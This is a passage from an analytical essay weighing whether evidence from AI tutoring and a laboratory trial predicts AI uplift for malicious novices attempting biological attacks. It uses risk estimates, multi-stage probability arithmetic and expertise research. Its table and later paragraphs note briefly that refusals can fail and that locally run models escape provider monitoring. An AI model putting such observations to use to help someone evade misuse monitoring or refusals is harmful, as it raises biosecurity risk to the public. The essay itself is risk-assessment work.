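Specialists regard cell culture as a skill that people learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group managed it with only the internet. Hong and colleagues say that this challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge makes the task difficult. AI also helped most clearly with this task, because people could get usable step-by-step instructions. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, one would expect beginners to fail at tasks that depend on touch and a trained eye, and AI to be least useful there.

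Molecular cloning depended more on information, since participants had to analyse DNA sequences and choose the right materials. The models often got both wrong. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than the control group, but their requests were correct about as often. This fits the argument about tacit knowledge less well than it fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that novices can't recognize bad guidance.

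How much newer models help beginners will depend partly on why the beginners fail. A more accurate model should help those who fail because the model gives them wrong information, but it may not help much if the problem is poor manual skill. The trial suggests that wrong information was at least part of the problem in cloning, although it can't show how many people would have succeeded with correct answers.

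Manual skill was still an obstacle. Before starting the other tasks, participants had to show that they could measure small amounts of liquid accurately, and so many failed at first that the researchers relaxed the entry requirement on the second day. Comparisons between tasks are unreliable because participants chose what to work on and could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so those who reached the later tasks were not a random selection.

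Both groups preferred YouTube to any single model, which gives the tacit-knowledge argument some support, since we would expect this if people learn physical work best by watching. A critic could reasonably cite the same preference in favour of the moderate form of the repackaging claim, because videos are already public and can do some of what a mentor does. But AI may still add something to a video. Huang's dental students all had videos, and those who also had ChatGPT did better.

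Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### The models and users of mid-2025

Participants began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, too late to make much difference. All of these models are well out of date, so the trial is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and they point to newer biology systems that make fewer errors in analysing sequences and planning experiments.

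Hong and colleagues describe earlier studies of AI in the laboratory as brief or as pilots with ten people or fewer, so those studies can't fill the gap.

The users may have limited the benefit as much as the models did. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but some hardly used AI at all. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, one of the few ways to show a chatbot what is happening on the bench. Hong and colleagues think that novices may not know enough to ask the right follow-up questions, and that more training in using AI could have helped.

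The evidence that AI explanations teach work with the hands is mixed. People who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Extra use may not help, or people may turn to a chatbot more often when their work is going badly, which would hide a benefit. ChatGPT had helped weaker dental students catch up, but AI did not appear to do the same for weaker participants in cell culture. People who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed, and their advantage was about the same with AI (an odds ratio of 1.84) as without it (1.95).

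Some rules also made the work harder than it would be for someone acting alone. Participants could use AI only during the sessions, and they could not study at home or ask another person for help. In other respects the trial was easier than a real project. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and simplified some tasks. They also set the tasks separately, so nobody had to use the product of one stage in the next.

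## Whether classroom results carry over to rare and difficult harm

The tutoring reply's fifth premise is that classroom results carry over to a person attempting a rare and difficult harmful project. Nobody can test this directly, because participants would have to attempt the harm. Anthropic calls its trials of weapons planning imperfect proxies, since a written plan doesn't test tacit knowledge, access to materials or persistence. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested hands-on work, but the researchers supplied the materials, paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study.

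The alternative is to compare a student with a malicious novice, someone who wants to cause mass harm and has no relevant training, and ask how each difference between them would change the benefit of AI.

### A student and a malicious novice

| Difference | Why AI might help a malicious novice less | Why AI might help a malicious novice more |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | A determined person would learn a lot without AI, and a half-hearted one gives up | A determined person works harder with the AI than a paid volunteer does |
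| Choice of goal | They can switch to a simpler kind of attack | They can choose a project that suits what the AI does well |
| Curriculum | Without one, they may not know what to ask | The AI can supply one, which students already have |
| Marking | Mistakes can stay hidden for months | The AI can comment on work that nobody else will see |
| Time | A long project gives them more chances to lose interest | Saving time matters more when the work takes months |
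| Materials | Explanation doesn't provide them | Better planning wastes fewer of them |
| Fear of detection | Conversations with a chatbot can leave records | They can't safely ask a teacher or colleague |
| The tutor | It may refuse, or be wrong about a specialist subject | Refusals don't always work, and newer models make fewer mistakes |

Critics and people worried about AI can both cite every row, so the list doesn't settle whether classroom results carry over to rare and difficult harm without evidence on how large each difference is.

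The best evidence concerns motivation and time. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI, uses past terrorist plots and a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters to estimate how long people would keep working on a biological attack. It assumes that 32% of those who put in at least one month would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. Many of those who stopped would presumably turn to an easier kind of attack.

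A critic can conclude from these figures that few malicious people would stay long enough to benefit from a patient tutor, but the figures also make any time saved valuable. If AI cut the work from twelve months to six, twice as many people would last long enough to finish, even if nobody ended up more capable. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, an online essay, makes a similar argument against the repackaging claim, in which sceptics say that a terrorist could eventually do with Google Scholar anything they could do with an LLM. The essay argues that capability is better understood in terms of the resources a task requires than as something a person either has or lacks.

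However, Righetti thinks AI would substantially increase the number of successes only if it saved enough time for people to succeed within three to six months. Righetti bases this on the survey, where the median forecast was that 0.8% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics would succeed at the laboratory work within three months, 3.5% within six and 7% within twelve. Few people last a year, but those who do would still account for 63% of the successes. The forecasts may be too optimistic about beginners, since forecasters also overestimated how many of Hong's participants would finish.

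The critics have the stronger case on feedback. Practice with feedback explains much of what tutors achieve, and students usually get that feedback quickly. Even Hong's participants could send in some of their work for analysis and get results within a day. Someone working in secret would have to arrange such analysis alone. They could see that an experiment had failed but often not why, and a novice can't easily check the AI's explanation.

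AI is more likely to be useful to someone who has no curriculum. In a classroom trial, both groups normally have a teacher or textbook that puts the material in order, so the trial doesn't measure how much that ordering helps. A malicious novice starts without a teacher or textbook to provide it. Whether they could get a good plan of study from a chatbot depends on whether they can ask for one and recognize its mistakes.

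Explanation does little to remove obstacles such as obtaining materials and the risk of arrest. However, many of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought these practical obstacles were much smaller than the scientific ones. Historical data offer only a rough check. In one database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 10 of the 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological weapons succeeded. Righetti warns that such databases probably miss many failures, and the cases were mostly simpler than the projects people worry about with AI.

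A chatbot is more attractive to people hiding their purpose, because they can't hire a tutor or speak openly to an expert. But many attackers are bad at keeping secrets. Righetti cites one study in which 26% of lone attackers had revealed specific intentions beforehand, and another in which 76% had given away something about their plans. Chatbot conversations aren't necessarily private, since Anthropic and other companies monitor their services for misuse, though they can't monitor a model that someone runs on their own computer.

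Classroom results could overstate how much AI explanations would help someone cause harm, because models may refuse harmful requests but have no reason to refuse questions about statistics. Hong's trial can't show how large this effect is, because its models ran without the usual classifiers. Zhang and colleagues found that novices rarely reported trouble with safeguards, but those novices were answering set questions, which is different from needing sensitive help for months.

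### What an average gain means for rare success

Even if the benefit of AI carried over from the classroom unchanged, the number of extra successes would depend on how rare success was to begin with. The table is based on the assumptions that ability follows a bell curve, everyone above a certain level succeeds, and help raises everyone's ability by the same amount.

| Share who succeed without help | With a gain of 0.3 SD | Risk ratio for 0.3 SD | With a gain of 2 SD |
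|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 1.5 | 88% |
| 5% | 8.9% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 2.1 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 2.6 | 14% |

On a bell curve, the top 5% of people are at least 1.645 SD above the average. If everyone gains 0.3 SD, the 8.9% of people who started at least 1.345 SD above the average now succeed.

When success is rarer, the same gain in scores multiplies the number of successes by more but adds fewer of them. If one person in a thousand succeeds without help, a gain of 0.3 SD multiplies successes by 2.6 but adds fewer than two people per thousand. People worried about AI will tend to quote the ratio, and critics the difference. Both numbers are correct, but estimating the risk also requires an estimate of how many people try.

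Bloom's figure would be misleading here because, as the last column shows, it turns a 5% success rate into 64% rather than about 9%.

Some evidence weighs against the assumption that everyone gains equally. Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI made students 10.6 percentage points more likely to get at least 60% on the same-day test, and 8.3 points more likely to get at least 40%. The estimates for higher scores were positive but smaller and imprecise. Scores rose in the middle of the distribution and hardly changed at either end. If AI help generally works this way, it produces fewer rare successes than the table suggests.

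But their tests were too short to show much about exceptional people. The first had five questions and the second had ten, so a student who already did well had little room to improve. And a group of 211 students probably wouldn't include anyone who can do something that only one person in a thousand can do.

The same average gain can have very different effects on rare success, depending on who gains. Suppose that everyone below the average gains 0.6 SD and everyone else gains nothing, for an average gain of 0.3 SD. Nobody new joins the 5% who succeed, because even the best of those helped are now only 0.6 SD above the old average. If the upper half gains the 0.6 SD instead, the share who succeed rises from 5% to almost 15%. In real studies, the Kenyan textbooks helped the strongest pupils, while ChatGPT mainly helped dental students with weaker spatial ability.

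The bell curve is also a guess. A logistic curve looks similar in the middle but has thicker tails, with more people at extreme scores. If ability follows a logistic curve, a gain of 0.3 SD raises a success rate of 5% to 8.3%, close to the bell curve's 8.9%. But it raises a rate of 0.1% to only 0.17%, compared with 0.26% on the bell curve. The choice of curve matters most for the rarest successes, and classroom trials are far too small to show which curve is right.

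### Projects with several stages

A difficult project usually has several stages, and failing at any one can end it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the chance of completing a cyberattack by multiplying the chances of succeeding at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. They tried to extend their risk model to biology but judged the evidence too limited to set a numerical threshold.

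Take an abstract project with four independent stages and a 30% chance of success at each. The overall chance is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%.

If help raises the chance of success at each stage by a factor of 1.3, from 30% to 39%, the overall chance of finishing nearly triples, to 2.3%.

Now suppose that explanation can't help with the fourth stage, perhaps because that stage depends on materials or physical skill. This table compares a fourth stage as hard as the others with one that is much harder.

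| Help with the first three stages | Overall chance if the fourth stage is 30% | Overall chance if the fourth stage is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81% | 0.027% |
| Each rises from 30% to 39% | 1.8% | 0.059% |
| Each becomes certain | 30% | 1% |

Explanations, however good, can't raise the overall chance above the chance at the stage they don't affect. This is the arithmetic behind the moderate form of the repackaging claim, and is similar to 1a3orn's "Blocker Principle". But the hard stage doesn't reduce the proportional increase. Raising the other three stages to 39% multiplies the overall chance by 2.2 in both columns. A critic who relies on the hard stage is saying that the project was so unlikely that doubling its chances doesn't matter much. That may be true, but it depends on whether the stage stays hard and how much harm a single success would do.

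Some critics go further and argue that a tool adds to the risk only if it affects the whole chain by itself. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns an AI model for biology, cites a mathematical argument against this view by Sandberg and Nelson (2020). They showed that making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain, which raises the chance of success. In the four-stage example, making one stage certain leaves three at 30% and raises the overall chance from 0.8% to 2.7%.

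Advice can also help by revealing a second way to complete a stage. Anterola and colleagues include such alternatives in their model. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Pointing out the second route would help more than teaching someone to do the first one slightly better. Studies that give students a single set task would not measure this benefit.

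The least realistic assumption in the example is that the stages are independent. Righetti points out that a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations is probably better than average, and so more likely to succeed at the eleventh. In the extreme case, the same 30% of people succeed at every stage, and the overall chance of success is 30%, not 0.8%. If help raises that share to 39%, the overall chance rises by a factor of only 1.3. Treating stages as independent therefore overstates both the difficulty of a project and the effect of modest help.

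Hong's results are a reason to avoid multiplying benefits in this way. Multiplying the pooled risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task across the three core tasks gives about 2.9, but the same analysis estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for finishing all three, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because the 1.42 is a prediction for a new task of the same kind, and both are very uncertain. Still, nothing in the trial suggests that small benefits at each task added up to a large one.

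Some warnings assume a much larger gain than those seen in classrooms. Righetti's risk estimate, for example, describes a future in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can do the laboratory work from about 1% to 11%, and also helps with planning. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Both figures are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%. Eleven specialists and forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower median estimates, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

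On a bell curve, going from 1% to 11% takes a gain of about 1.1 SD, while a gain of 0.3 SD would raise the rate only to about 2.1%. Righetti describes a possible future and doesn't claim that AI has already reached it. But supporting the scenario with tutoring research would require an effect that is well above the usual averages and also holds for laboratory work.

### Whether people with some training gain more

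The reply based on tutoring studies is about beginners, but AI may be more useful to people who already know something about the subject. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can catch a model's mistakes and fit its suggestions into work they already understand, and the results of exercises at Google and Anthropic also supported this view. If this is generally true, trials with novices underestimate how much AI helps the people closest to being able to cause harm.

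Hong's trial can't settle whether classroom results carry over to rare and difficult harm. The benefit of AI in cell culture did not differ significantly between participants with more and less biology experience, but all of them were laboratory beginners.

Research on teaching has often found the opposite pattern. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews studies since the mid-1990s of how prior knowledge affects how well different teaching methods work. The expertise reversal effect occurs when one method works better than another for beginners but worse for people who know more. Researchers usually attribute this to people's limited ability to hold new ideas in mind at once. An explanation saves a beginner from searching for a solution, but someone who already knows the solution has to use attention to compare the explanation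 with their own knowledge.

The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment with extracts from Shakespeare's plays. Novices understood more when each line came with a modern translation and notes. Experts did better with the original text alone, because they couldn't help checking the notes against their own interpretations.

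*The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) tested explanations more directly, with 93 students learning about statistics. The researchers made some students relative "experts" by giving them an introductory text with added examples and illustrations. Students then learned from a computer program with or without explanations. The expertise reversal effect appeared when students had to apply the ideas to new problems, but not when they only had to remember the material.

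This effect is a good reason to doubt that an explanation written for beginners helps an expert, but it doesn't show that AI can't help trained biologists. "Expertise" in these experiments can mean having read a better introduction, which is far from professional skill. The Chartered College of Teaching also notes that the reversal is often incomplete, and that experts still usually outperform novices whichever method both groups use. More importantly, the learners in these experiments couldn't change the material they received. A biologist using a chatbot wouldn't normally ask for a beginner's explanation, and can skip the basics and ask about one specific problem.

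Neither pattern holds as a general rule. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, pooled 8,776 effect sizes and found that, on average, what people knew beforehand barely predicted how much they gained (a correlation of −0.06). But the correlation in any particular setting could plausibly lie between −0.69 and 0.62, so prior knowledge can help or hinder learning a great deal, depending on the task and the teaching.

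Which group matters more for risk also depends on each group's size and how many of its members would try. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money for such a project, and that 20% of them could do the laboratory work. Righetti also estimates that about 20 million people have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and enough money, and that 1% of them could do it. If both groups gained 0.3 SD, about 14,000 more people with doctorates and about 230,000 more people with bachelor's degrees would be able to do the work.

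Almost none of these people would ever want to cause an epidemic, and Righetti assumes that those with doctorates are ten times as likely to try as the less trained group. On that assumption, the less trained group contributes only about 1.6 times as much of the added risk from laboratory ability as people with doctorates. If people with doctorates gained 0.5 SD while the others gained 0.3, people with doctorates would contribute slightly more. All of these inputs are judgements with wide ranges, but a fairly small difference in how much each group benefits from AI could change which group accounts for most of the added risk.
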